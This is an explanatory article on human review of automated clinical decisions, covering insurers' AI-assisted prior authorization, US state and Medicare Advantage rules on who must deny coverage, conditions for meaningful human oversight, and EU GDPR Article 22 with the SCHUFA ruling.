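# Human review of automated clinical decisions and the protection of clinicians' judgment

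## Who decides about a patient's care, and where software enters

Human review of automated clinical decisions means that a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional examines software's output about a patient and can reach a different conclusion. It matters because insurers, hospitals and public programmes now use software to sort requests for care, recommend treatment and measure how clinicians work. Legislators, regulators and unions have responded with rules meant to protect clinician discretion, which is a licensed professional's freedom to decide what a particular patient needs, within the standard of care and the scope of the licence. Most of these rules are American, and they have multiplied since 2024. European law instead addresses the issue through the rights of the person affected by an automated decision.

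### One patient, three decisions

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has had a stroke. After a week in hospital she can sit up but not walk, and her doctor orders a stay in an inpatient rehabilitation facility for intensive therapy. She is insured through Medicare Advantage, in which private plans deliver the benefits of Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely requires approval in advance. Her plan requires it because such stays are expensive. Medicare paid $24,000 on average for one in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF.

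Utilization review is a health plan's assessment of whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. It is called prior authorization when the insurer does it before the care begins. Insurers can also review care while the patient is receiving it or afterward, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

Software usually reads the request first. Executives at UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, say that artificial intelligence does not decide whether to approve or deny care, and Cigna and Aetna have said much the same. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals, calls this technically true. The software approves the straightforward requests and sends the others to a clinician, so that "technology determines which cases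 enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter's company works for hospitals, which are on the other side of these disputes, but her account of the sorting is consistent with the insurers'. A few companies may also use software to deny requests. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the state insurance regulators' association, which found that 68 percent of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring such tools to approve prior authorizations and 12 percent to deny them.

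An insurer makes an adverse determination when it denies, reduces or ends coverage on medical grounds. The federal rule for Medicare Advantage, as reproduced by FindLaw, also covers refusing the type or level of service the patient believes she should have, cutting short an approved course of treatment, and failing to approve care in time. A plan that offers our patient a nursing facility (about $16,000 a stay) has therefore still refused her rehabilitation. In June 2024 the 19 largest Medicare Advantage companies turned down 54 percent of initial requests for rehabilitation facilities, and the first refusal delayed care by five to six days on average. Patients usually spend those days in a hospital bed, where, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026), the risk of infections and falls rises.

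While she waits, the hospital's record system calculates that she is at high risk of deteriorating and sends the nurse an alert. The system is an example of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient's care. The nurse has just been at the bedside, thinks the alert is wrong and does not follow it. Departing from the software's recommendation in this way is called an override. US law takes some account of this possibility. In 2016, Congress exempted certain decision support software from regulation as a medical device, subject to conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists among them that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it.

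Meanwhile, a dashboard in the ward manager's office records that the nurse took eleven minutes over the alert, against a ward average of six. That figure is about her, not the patient, and whether it amounts to a decision depends on what the hospital does with it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses two examples to distinguish automated decisions from human ones. The decision is automated when an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift from his predicted productivity, but human when a personnel manager looks over the clocking-in data and then warns someone for being late.

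Software enters decisions about coverage, treatment and the clinician's own performance, which are easily confused. When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the doctor is still formally free to provide it, but if it costs $24,000, that freedom is worth little to most patients. When software recommends a treatment, the clinician makes the final decision, but the recommendation shapes what she looks at first. A performance measure concerns no particular patient but may affect every later case, because a nurse who knows that someone is timing her has a reason to accept the next alert quickly.

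### Why protect a clinician's judgment, and why limit it

Doctors' organisations present clinical independence as a condition of good care rather than a privilege of the profession. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Seoul on Professional Autonomy and Clinical Independence* (2008) describes it as the freedom to exercise professional judgment without undue influence from outsiders. One reason for this freedom is that patients differ from averages. A rule derived from thousands of past stroke patients may be right for most of them but wrong for a woman who lives alone up three flights of stairs. A model can use only what is in her record, which may not mention the stairs. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) makes the general point that what holds for a large part of a population may not hold for the individual the decision is about.

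If the patient goes home too early and falls, her doctor may have to answer to a licensing board or a court. Holding a person responsible for a decision that somebody else controls is unfair, and it is unwise because whoever controls the decision then has less reason to take care.

Patients also need someone to argue for them. Hannah Garden-Monheit, whose father lost a leg to cancer, says that UnitedHealthcare refused him rehabilitation several times, first citing the cancer and later his "progress", because he had learned to hop from his bed to a chair. The family gave up. She tells the story in Common Dreams' *Advocates Call for End of Deadly Tactic Used by For-Profit Health Insurers*. She also co-wrote a policy brief calling for a ban on prior authorization in its current form, so this is a partisan's account of one case. But her argument does not depend on the case. The doctor has examined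 the patient, whereas the insurer is distant, has not done so and gains financially from refusing care. Under federal rules, a Medicare Advantage plan may not forbid a provider to advise or advocate for a patient, as Marting explains in a contract guide for Kansas hospitals.

The opposing case starts from differences in how doctors practise. Suppose one of two hospitals with similar stroke patients sends twice as many to rehabilitation. If both groups recover equally well, the first hospital is buying unnecessary care, but if the second group does worse, the second hospital is withholding care. The doctors can't tell which is true because they see only their own patients, whereas an institution with data on both groups can. The Cato Institute's *Getting Beyond Managed Care Backlash*, a 1998 defence of insurers' methods, describes utilization management as supervising physicians' practice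 patterns so that patients get appropriate treatment, and enough of it, as clinical studies indicate. Software makes this supervision faster and more consistent, and it applies criteria that an auditor can inspect and improve.

Unnecessary care can also harm patients. An objection to a patients' rights bill, kept in the Alaska Legislature's files, warned that giving providers nearly unlimited autonomy would expose patients to unnecessary hospital stays and let one practitioner ignore what professional peers had decided. Other people also pay for unnecessary care. The Heritage Foundation's *The Patient's Bill of Rights* calls utilization review essential to cost-effective medicine and credits it with restraining premiums. A federal advisory commission on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, cites studies in which prior authorization lowered spending without harming quality,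 though it also lists delayed care and declines in health among its drawbacks. When the money is public, officials must also answer for error and fraud, which is the government's argument for its current pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients describe the pilot as "horrendous". Doctors who earn a fee for each service have as much of a financial interest in decisions about care as insurers do.

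The World Medical Association accepts much of this. Its declaration says that the evidence base limits autonomy, that scarce resources make priority-setting essential, and that peer review may impose reasonable restrictions. The remaining disagreement is over whom to trust to limit doctors' decisions, and the insurers' best argument also applies to them. Their denial rates ranged from 2 to 25 percent in 2025, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). Differences in members and services may explain some of that spread. They seem less likely to explain why some companies reversed 14 percent of their rehabilitation denials on appeal and others as many as 86 percent, as federal investigators found in HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The investigators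 could not say how many denials were wrong, but they observed that a plan which wrongly denies care is not giving taxpayers what they paid for. Accountability for public money is therefore as much a reason to check insurers as to check doctors.

### From managed care to machine learning

American insurers gained much of their control over treatment through managed care, which spread widely in the 1980s and 1990s. The best-known form, the health maintenance organization (HMO), typically required patients to use doctors in its network and to get a referral from a primary physician before seeing a specialist. It also reviewed expensive care in advance. Critics feared that patients in such plans would not get all the care they needed (Congressional Research Service, 2001).

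Particular cases moved legislators more than the general fear did. Insurers had cut hospital stays after childbirth so short that the press called the practice "drive-through delivery". Within a year of the headlines, 27 states required coverage of longer stays, typically 48 hours. *Managed care; where do we go from here?* gives that count and also describes the case of a 30-year-old Colorado woman with uterine cancer, whose doctor recommended a full hysterectomy but whose HMO would pay only for a partial one. Her mother, who chaired a health committee in the state legislature, described the refusal at a hearing in 1998.

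In one year of the 1990s, 35 states passed 56 laws to regulate or weaken HMOs, according to Time's *Backlash Against HMOs*. Psychiatric News' *Long and Winding Road* reported that Texas became the first state to let patients sue their managed care plans, in 1997. The right to an independent appeal proved more durable. By October 1999, 31 states and the District of Columbia let patients appeal an HMO's refusal to an outside reviewer, according to FindLaw's *Health Industry Alert* (1999), and Texans were apparently using the reviewers far more than the courts. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended this right to everyone with private coverage.

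Insurers scaled back their most aggressive reviewing around 2000, but it is doubtful that patient protection laws had much to do with it. Taken together, the laws did not generally increase patients' use of care or their satisfaction with it, and insurers may have been influenced more by the prospect of lawsuits and bad publicity than by what the laws required.

Hospitals adopted software separately from insurers. Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, introduced an electronic health record with the firm Epic in 2004. Nurses there found that such systems also analysed the notes they stored and settled matters that staff would otherwise have decided, such as discharge times and staffing needs. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces one American union's hostility to clinical AI to that experience. Insurers had long run requests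 through fixed decision trees, but newer machine learning models learn from past claims and predict the coverage decision. Hospitals also used machine learning to add predictions of patients' risks to their records. By 2025, 84 percent of surveyed insurers were using machine learning or other AI somewhere in their business, and states had begun to write laws about who must decide to refuse care.

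### Four protections, and what makes a review real

Four protections may apply in the stroke patient's case. The first is a required human decision between the software's sorting and the letter of refusal. A common American version is the sole-basis rule, which allows software to contribute to an adverse determination but not to be its only ground. The second is an appeal, which happens after the letter and only if the patient or someone on her behalf starts one. The insurer reconsiders, and the case may then go to external review by a body independent of the insurer. The third is a right to override, which lets the nurse depart from the hospital software's recommendation when the alert appears at the bedside but does not affect the insurer's recommendation. The fourth is a set of limits on monitoring, which restrict what the hospital may record about the nurse on the dashboard and what it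 may do to her based on that record.

Putting a person at one of these points does not guarantee that they will change anything. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. The insurer's doctor who receives our patient's request needs the patient's actual record and the reasons for the software's output, not just a flag, and a caseload that leaves time to read them. The doctor also needs to know rehabilitation medicine and where the software tends to fail, and to be able to approve the stay without repercussions.

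Regulators have turned these conditions into things an auditor could check. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, whether their training covers known failures, and whether their job description explicitly allows them to override the system. The ICO adds that the review must happen while the outcome can still change, and in every case, because spot checks leave some people with no review.

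One missing condition can be enough to make the others ineffective, and in practice several are often missing at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers had the power to change the result. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overriding it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-options" for such choices, which only seem to let a person influence the system.

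Their own list of conditions includes one missing from the four, which is that the reviewer must want to prevent the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019 and sent out debt notices, shows why they include it. Staff understood enough to stop a wrong notice and in theory had the power to do so, but management set targets for volume, and many employees passed the notices through without proper review. It seems more useful to treat this as a failure of authority than of motive, since employers can change targets more easily than they can change people's characters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise defines authority as requiring that reviewers can override without harming their careers under a measure of throughput. By that test, a nurse whose manager holds her eleven minutes against her has lost some of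 her right to override, even if the hospital's policy on alerts grants it.

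## Laws that require a clinician to make the decision to deny coverage

The insurer's software has recommended refusing the stroke patient's request for rehabilitation, and the request is now with the insurer's doctor. The doctor's duties before the insurer sends a letter depend on who regulates the plan. Federal rules govern her Medicare Advantage plan, while state law governs a policy that a younger patient buys for herself. Nearly all of these rules require a licensed professional to review the case before coverage is denied. They differ in what that person must read, how much the software may influence the decision, and whether anyone could later prove that the review took place.

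### The Medicare Advantage rule

The federal rule, in *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* (eCFR, 2026), has applied since January 2024. Its central provision does not mention software. It requires a plan to base each finding on medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's own medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Under a companion provision, a physician or other appropriate professional must review the decision before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must have expertise in the relevant field and know Medicare's criteria.

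The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied these provisions to algorithms in a memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). Software may assist with a decision, but a plan breaks the rule if the software decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's record. Suppose a program predicts that a patient will need 16 days in a nursing facility. The plan can't stop paying on day 17 for that reason alone. Someone must reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care. (A class action filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of letting a model override treating doctors.)

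The memo also restricts the criteria for denying coverage, which may matter more than the presence of a reviewer. A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence. Software may not apply unpublished criteria or change the criteria over time. This is a problem for a model trained on past claims, because its effective criteria are statistical weights that nobody has written down or published.

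The reviewing doctor can check the stroke patient's case against published criteria. If the patient meets Medicare's criteria for the type of facility her doctor ordered, CMS does not allow the plan to send her somewhere cheaper, although the plan may offer her the alternative. The treating doctor's judgment carries even more weight for admission to an acute hospital. The plan may examine whether the admitting physician reasonably expected the patient to need care lasting past two midnights, but it should defer to that judgment if the record supports it. A reviewer therefore cannot refuse coverage just because they would have judged the case differently. None of the state laws below gives the treating clinician's judgment that much weight.

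For 2024, CMS planned to audit plans serving about 88 percent of Medicare Advantage members, with physicians rereading denied requests. Its penalties range from warning letters to fines and limits on enrolling or marketing to new members. Refusals still remained common under the rule. In its sixth month, the largest companies refused 54 percent of requests for rehabilitation facilities. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, CMS proposed further requirements for automated systems in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

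### California's version

Before 2025, California already allowed only licensed professionals competent in the clinical issues involved to deny coverage on medical grounds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, added conditions on software. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer or its contractor uses in utilization review before, during or after treatment. The tool must take account of the individual's history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data.

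The act prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Summaries often describe it less strictly, as a ban on using software as the sole basis for these decisions. A licensed professional must make the determination after considering the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, so reading only the software's summary does not meet the requirement.

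The act is less clear on two points. Software that approves simple requests in seconds and queues the rest has arguably delayed the rest, and the act does not specify whether such sorting counts as a delay. The act also reserves "a determination of medical necessity" for professionals, which taken literally includes approvals. But its older provisions require a license only for denying or modifying a request, so the more natural reading is that software may approve one.

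When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This modest requirement makes it harder for reviewers to avoid questions about their denials. Disclosure about the software is weaker because it appears in written policies, which the insurer files with the regulator and provides on request, so a patient may never learn that software was used in her case. The regulator may inspect the tool, must check compliance in its periodic surveys of health plans, and can impose a penalty for each failure. A willful violation by a health plan is a crime.

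### What the later laws permit

The sole-basis rule is the most common formula in the laws that followed. It takes up one sentence of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), and other parts of the act seem likely to have more effect. A physician must make every adverse determination on a prior authorization, but if the person requesting the care is not a physician, a peer in the same or a similar field may make it instead. The treating clinician can ask for a peer-to-peer review. An insurer may not reward or punish its reviewers according to how many denials they issue or uphold, which protects their authority to approve care. However, the act does not limit how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour. If the insurer misses its deadline, the care is automatically authorized, which protects the patient from delay but also gives the insurer a reason to hurry its reviewers.

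Nebraska insurers must tell the state, their members and their network's clinicians whether they use AI in utilization review, and must also post this publicly. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) doesn't require this disclosure. It expressly allows software to perform the first review of a request, but not to be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it. "Downgrade" includes substituting a lower level of care, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by approving a nursing facility in place of rehabilitation. From January 2027, a reviewer in the same or a similar specialty must make the decision and sign a statement of the reasons. The insurer must also send the treating clinician, but not the patient, an attestation of the reviewer's training.

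Alabama has a sole-basis rule and also requires insurers to certify to the regulator each year that their AI does not rely on group data sets or discriminate, and that they monitor its accuracy (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Washington's SB 5395 combines the sole-basis rule with California's list of things the reviewer must consider. Washington insurers must also give the patient and clinician the credentials of the professional responsible for a denial, and report what percentage of their denials AI "aided" (National Law Review, *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026). That percentage could be useful to a regulator only if all insurers count aided denials the same way. A company whose software sorts every request could report nearly 100 percent if it counts every request the software sorted, or nearly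 zero if it counts only explicit recommendations to deny.

Texas legislators considered three versions of the same bill in 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), as introduced, barred the use of software as the sole basis for an adverse determination. The Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 815* (2025), produced by a Senate committee, was far stricter and barred software from suggesting, recommending or assisting in an adverse determination. When a physician had ordered the care, it required a physician of the same or a similar specialty to make the decision. It also required the explanation of benefits that insurers send to patients to disclose any use of AI.

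None of that remained in the final text, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, which passed the Senate 30 to 0 and the House 116 to 13. It forbids using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" but allows software for "administrative support". The Kansas researchers take this to mean that insurers may use AI only for administration and detecting fraud. The Texas Medical Association, which backed the bill, takes it to mean in its *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) that a trained and qualified person must make the determination. Only the second reading would allow software to recommend a denial to the person deciding.

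Utah's SB 319 requires whoever refuses a request on clinical grounds to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Arizona enacted similar wording in 2025 and gave the duty to the insurer's medical director. Earlier drafts in Arizona had targeted AI, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), but the final version covers every source, so it also applies to a doctor who signs whatever a nurse or an outside contractor has recommended.

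Georgia's SB 444 allows AI to take part in decisions but not to issue an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review in which a clinical peer participates. A peer who participates does not necessarily make the decision, although the law also says that AI must not supersede the peer's judgment. Lawyers and journalists have summarized the law differently. Silverboard and colleagues describe a requirement that a licensed provider review and approve the denial, while Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) describes a rule against using AI as the sole basis.

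The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) has the most detailed requirements for records. An insurer's system must produce and keep audit logs, and the insurer must tell state agencies where in the process it uses AI, what qualifications its reviewers hold and whether a person must approve a denial. The act opens by warning about software that "materially" influences denials without meaningful human oversight. Its operative rule is narrower and bars only a denial issued solely on the software's output, without a competent professional's "review and approval". An insurer can comply by having software draft the denial and a clinician approve it.

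The strictest of these proposals, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026), would have required a physician who had personally reviewed the medical record to sign every adverse determination and take responsibility for the clinical judgment. If software had contributed materially to a denial, the law would have presumed the denial invalid until the insurer showed that a clinician had reached it independently. The state Senate withdrew the bill on May 28, 2026.

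| Law | What software may not do | What the clinician must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | Decide from group data instead of the patient's record | Review the denial, with expertise in the relevant field | In force since January 2024 |
| California SB 1120 | Deny, delay or modify care | Consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | In force since January 2025 |
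| Nebraska LB 77 | Be the sole basis for denial, delay or modification | Make the adverse determination | In force; signed June 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | Make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" | No new duty in the act | Covers plans issued or renewed since January 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Be the sole means of denial, delay or modification | Consider the same three things as in California | In force since June 2026 |
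| Iowa HF 2635 | Be the sole basis for denial, delay or downgrade | Make the decision and sign the reasons | Software rule in force since July 2026; reviewer rules start January 2027 |
| Alabama SB 63 | Make the decision alone | Look to the patient's own circumstances | In force since October 2026 |
| Utah SB 319 | Be all that the reviewer relies on | Exercise independent medical judgment | Starts January 2027 |
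| Georgia SB 444 | Issue a denial before human review, or supersede a peer's judgment | Take part in the review | Starts January 2027 |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | Be the sole ground, without human approval | Review and approve the denial | Starts January 2027 |
| Louisiana SB 246 | Deny, delay or modify care | Personally review the record and sign | Withdrawn May 2026 |

### A doctor who agrees after a glance

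A 60-year-old woman might have the same stroke but hold a policy that state law governs. The software recommends refusing rehabilitation because a nurse's note from Monday describes her as too tired for intensive therapy. A licensed physician with suitable training opens the case, reads the recommendation and clicks "agree" after twenty seconds. He does not open Wednesday's note, in which the therapist records that she completed two full sessions.

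Under Nebraska's sole-basis rule, the insurer has a good defense because a physician with the right qualifications made the determination, and his agreement with the algorithm is arguably a second basis for it. The patient could reply that the physician added nothing, so the algorithm was still the only real basis. That seems to be what happened, but she would have to prove it, and the act does not require the insurer to record what its physician read.

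The Texas wording gives her a better argument. If the recommendation led the doctor to refuse, the software seems to have made the decision at least "partly", and the act's definition of an automated decision system includes systems that only suggest or recommend. The insurer would respond that legislators considered a version of the bill that banned suggesting and recommending, but passed one that banned only making the decision. Both readings are defensible, and on the insurer's reading the doctor's glance is lawful.

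A doctor who denies coverage after a twenty-second glance, relying solely on an automated recommendation and exercising no independent judgment, would violate Utah's law once it takes effect. But he could say that he did think about the case, and that twenty seconds was enough because he had seen a thousand like it. A rule about how a reviewer thinks is hard to enforce without evidence of what the reviewer did.

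This is an advantage of the lists in California and Washington. Considering a patient's history is also partly mental, but an access log can show that the doctor never opened it. Colorado's audit logs could provide similar evidence, although the act requires them of the AI system and does not specify that they must record the human reviewer's actions. Louisiana's bill would have avoided much of the difficulty by making the insurer prove that the review was independent. For a patient with no access to the insurer's records, the burden of proof may matter more than whether the law uses "solely" or "partly".

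The big insurers maintain that their software never issues a denial. If so, most of these laws forbid something the companies don't do anyway, which may explain why some accept them easily. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska listed the sole-basis rule among the benefits of its state's act, which it had helped negotiate with hospitals and doctors. The industry was less receptive to a national model law. When a council of state insurance legislators discussed one in 2025, the American Medical Association spoke in favor of limits on AI in claims decisions, and insurers' representatives called any model premature.

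The insurers' statement can be true even when a doctor only glances at a case and clicks "agree". It addresses the claim that no human takes part, but not whether the doctor would ever have reached a different decision.

### Why software may approve but not deny

Most of these laws let software approve requests, and Colorado's expressly permits "expedited approvals". The best justification for treating denials differently is that a request for care already contains one clinician's judgment. An approval leaves that judgment in place, but a denial by software alone overrides it without any clinician having decided that the patient should not receive the care.

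Insurers' incentives are another reason to require a person for denials but not for approvals. An insurer already has reason to look for wrongful approvals, because they cost it money, but it has much less reason to look for wrongful denials. Requiring a person to make approvals too would also delay them for the patients whose cases are clearest.

The argument for these laws is weaker when the treating doctor's judgment is the problem, as it may be when a surgeon is paid per operation. Surgeons may also learn which phrases in a request produce an instant approval. A Medicare Advantage insurer can't easily correct a mistaken approval, because once it has approved care in advance it may not later refuse payment for lack of medical necessity, except for good cause or where there is reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. Indiana's HB 1271 restricts the use of AI by both insurers and providers.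 It bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim (paying it at a cheaper billing code) unless a professional has reviewed the record. It also bars providers from using AI to submit claims that no provider or billing professional has checked.

Still, these are reasons to audit approvals rather than to require a doctor for each one. An insurer can tighten its software's threshold or check a sample of approved requests without making any patient wait.

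Approving some requests automatically affects what happens to the others. Suppose software clears 800 of 1,000 requests and passes 200 to a doctor. The doctor knows that the software did not approve any of these requests and may come to treat that as evidence against the patients. If the software is slower to clear people whose records look unusual, those people also wait longer, even if the doctor eventually approves them all. Maryland comes close to monitoring these effects. Its insurers report their adverse decisions every quarter, with the type of service and whether software was involved, and the insurance commissioner may investigate a significant rise. But a count of denials does not include the patients who waited and then won approval.

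Partial approvals are another weak point. If a doctor orders twenty-one days of rehabilitation and a program authorizes seven, it has refused fourteen. Unless the law covers such decisions, an insurer could automate a large share of its refusals by labeling them approvals. California and Nebraska cover them by including decisions to "modify" care, and Iowa by including downgrades.

### Where state law stops

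Many insured Americans fall outside these state laws. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal statute on workplace benefits, overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans but lets states regulate insurance. State rules on utilization review therefore generally apply when an employer buys a policy from an insurer, but not when the employer is self-insured, which means that it pays the claims itself, though it may hire an insurer to administer them. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans. The same company's software and the same doctor could handle the denials of two patients in Omaha, and Nebraska's act would protect only the one whose employer had bought a policy. A patient who sues under ERISA can usually recover the cost of the benefit but not damages for the harm that the denial caused.

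States have even less control over Medicare Advantage, because federal law displaces their rules on everything except licensing and solvency. The 74-year-old's protection therefore comes from CMS alone. California's act covers the state's Medicaid managed care plans only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approval.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and this one does not seem to have deterred legislators. Becker's Payer Issues counted seven state laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, and Indiana and Maryland bring the total to at least nine. A court ruling or an act of Congress could do more to weaken these laws. Laws like Arizona's might survive better than most, because they require a medical director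 to exercise independent judgment, which is a rule about doctors and does not depend on any definition of AI.

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, has proposed a way around ERISA in an article due to appear in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2027. She argues that states should regulate the software as a product instead of regulating the plan that uses it. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a favorable review by another law professor, describes the proposal, which borrows from federal regulation of high-risk medical devices. A vendor would have to validate a coverage algorithm before selling it and monitor its performance afterward. New state offices staffed by data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would enforce the rules, and patients could sue. Because the duties would fall on vendors, a program would have to meet the same standard whichever plan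 bought it.

The legal reasoning is that ERISA has never displaced general product safety laws merely because benefit plans buy the products. Oliva concedes that courts might see a law about coverage algorithms differently. Even then, she argues, the law would still apply to state and local government plans, church plans, Medicaid plans, Medicare Advantage and insured employer plans, and would exclude only self-insured employer plans. Including Medicare Advantage seems optimistic, because federal law leaves states little room to regulate it. The distinction between product and plan is also less clear when an insurer builds its own software, because the same company is then both the vendor and the one making the coverage decision.

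Oliva's proposal to require validation would address whether the software is any good, which most of the human-review laws barely do. A hurried reviewer does much less harm if the software wrongly recommends denial in one case out of fifty than if it does so in one out of five. Oliva responds to the objection that validation would stifle innovation by saying that if the requirement makes a clinically unsound algorithm unprofitable, it has worked. But validation would not make the doctor read the patient's latest note, and a program that is right about most stroke patients can still be wrong about one whose condition has just improved.

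## European rights to human intervention in automated decisions

The American laws specify who at the insurer must make a denial, while European law gives rights to the person affected by a decision. She can use them against an insurer, a hospital, a bank or an employer. These rights do not depend on who funds her insurance, so Europe has no equivalent of the American gap for self-insured employers. But a patient's clinicians do not share her rights, and the person who intervenes at her request need not be a doctor.

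The two main European laws on human intervention in automated decisions are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own. The AI Act puts duties on companies that build certain systems and on organisations that use them. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced the part on automated decisions.

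### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has one of those effects.

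The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. An automatic refusal of an online loan application counts as a decision, and an automatic refusal to pay for the stroke patient's rehabilitation would too. An automatic approval probably also counts, since it has legal effects as well. Unlike most of the American laws, Article 22 does not treat approvals and denials differently.

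In health care, disputes are usually about the second condition, because a clinician is nearly always involved. If a person really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British law by a London public-sector innovation body and a law firm, points out that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that data protection law may also require such review. An organisation may avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer, so it has a reason to exaggerate what the reviewer does.

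The effect must be legal, such as losing a right to payment, or comparably serious. A three-hour wait would be serious for someone having a stroke but perhaps not for someone with a sprained ankle.

A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the patient, a law authorises it and protects her interests, or she has explicitly consented. The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so the patient does not have to object first. When an exception applies, she can give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a person at the organisation to intervene. A law that authorises automation must provide at least these rights. The person therefore becomes involved after the software has decided, much as in an appeal. The GDPR does not require this person to be a clinician or to be independent of the organisation, and the right to contest a refusal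 does not entitle the patient to the treatment.

The exceptions are narrower for health data. They don't include necessity for a contract, so an insurer can't use that to justify automatic refusals based on medical records. It needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. Hospitals normally process health data under a separate provision for diagnosis and treatment, which does not permit solely automated decisions. Consent is also a weak legal basis, because it must be freely given and a patient who needs care cannot easily refuse.

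### When a score is the decision

The Court's 2023 ruling on credit scoring bears on any organisation whose staff act on a score. A lender in Germany turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted the data, which it considered a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

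The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The Court held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role.

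The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave and did not itself examine what bank employees do with a score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says the ruling covers a bank whose staff take part in the decision but follow the score nearly every time. If that is right, a hospital can't avoid Article 22 just by having a nurse confirm what the software recommends.

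### A triage score that the nurse nearly always follows

Suppose software in an emergency department uses each new patient's symptoms and vital signs to assign an urgency level from one (most urgent) to five. A nurse can change the level but does so for only 3 patients in 100. A man whose stroke has unusual symptoms gets level four and waits three hours.

The software produces the patient's triage level by itself. That level determines how long he waits, and the wait may leave him unable to speak. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the level is itself the automated decision if the nurse draws strongly on it. The hospital would then need either his explicit consent, which a confused patient can hardly give, or a law authorising automated triage.

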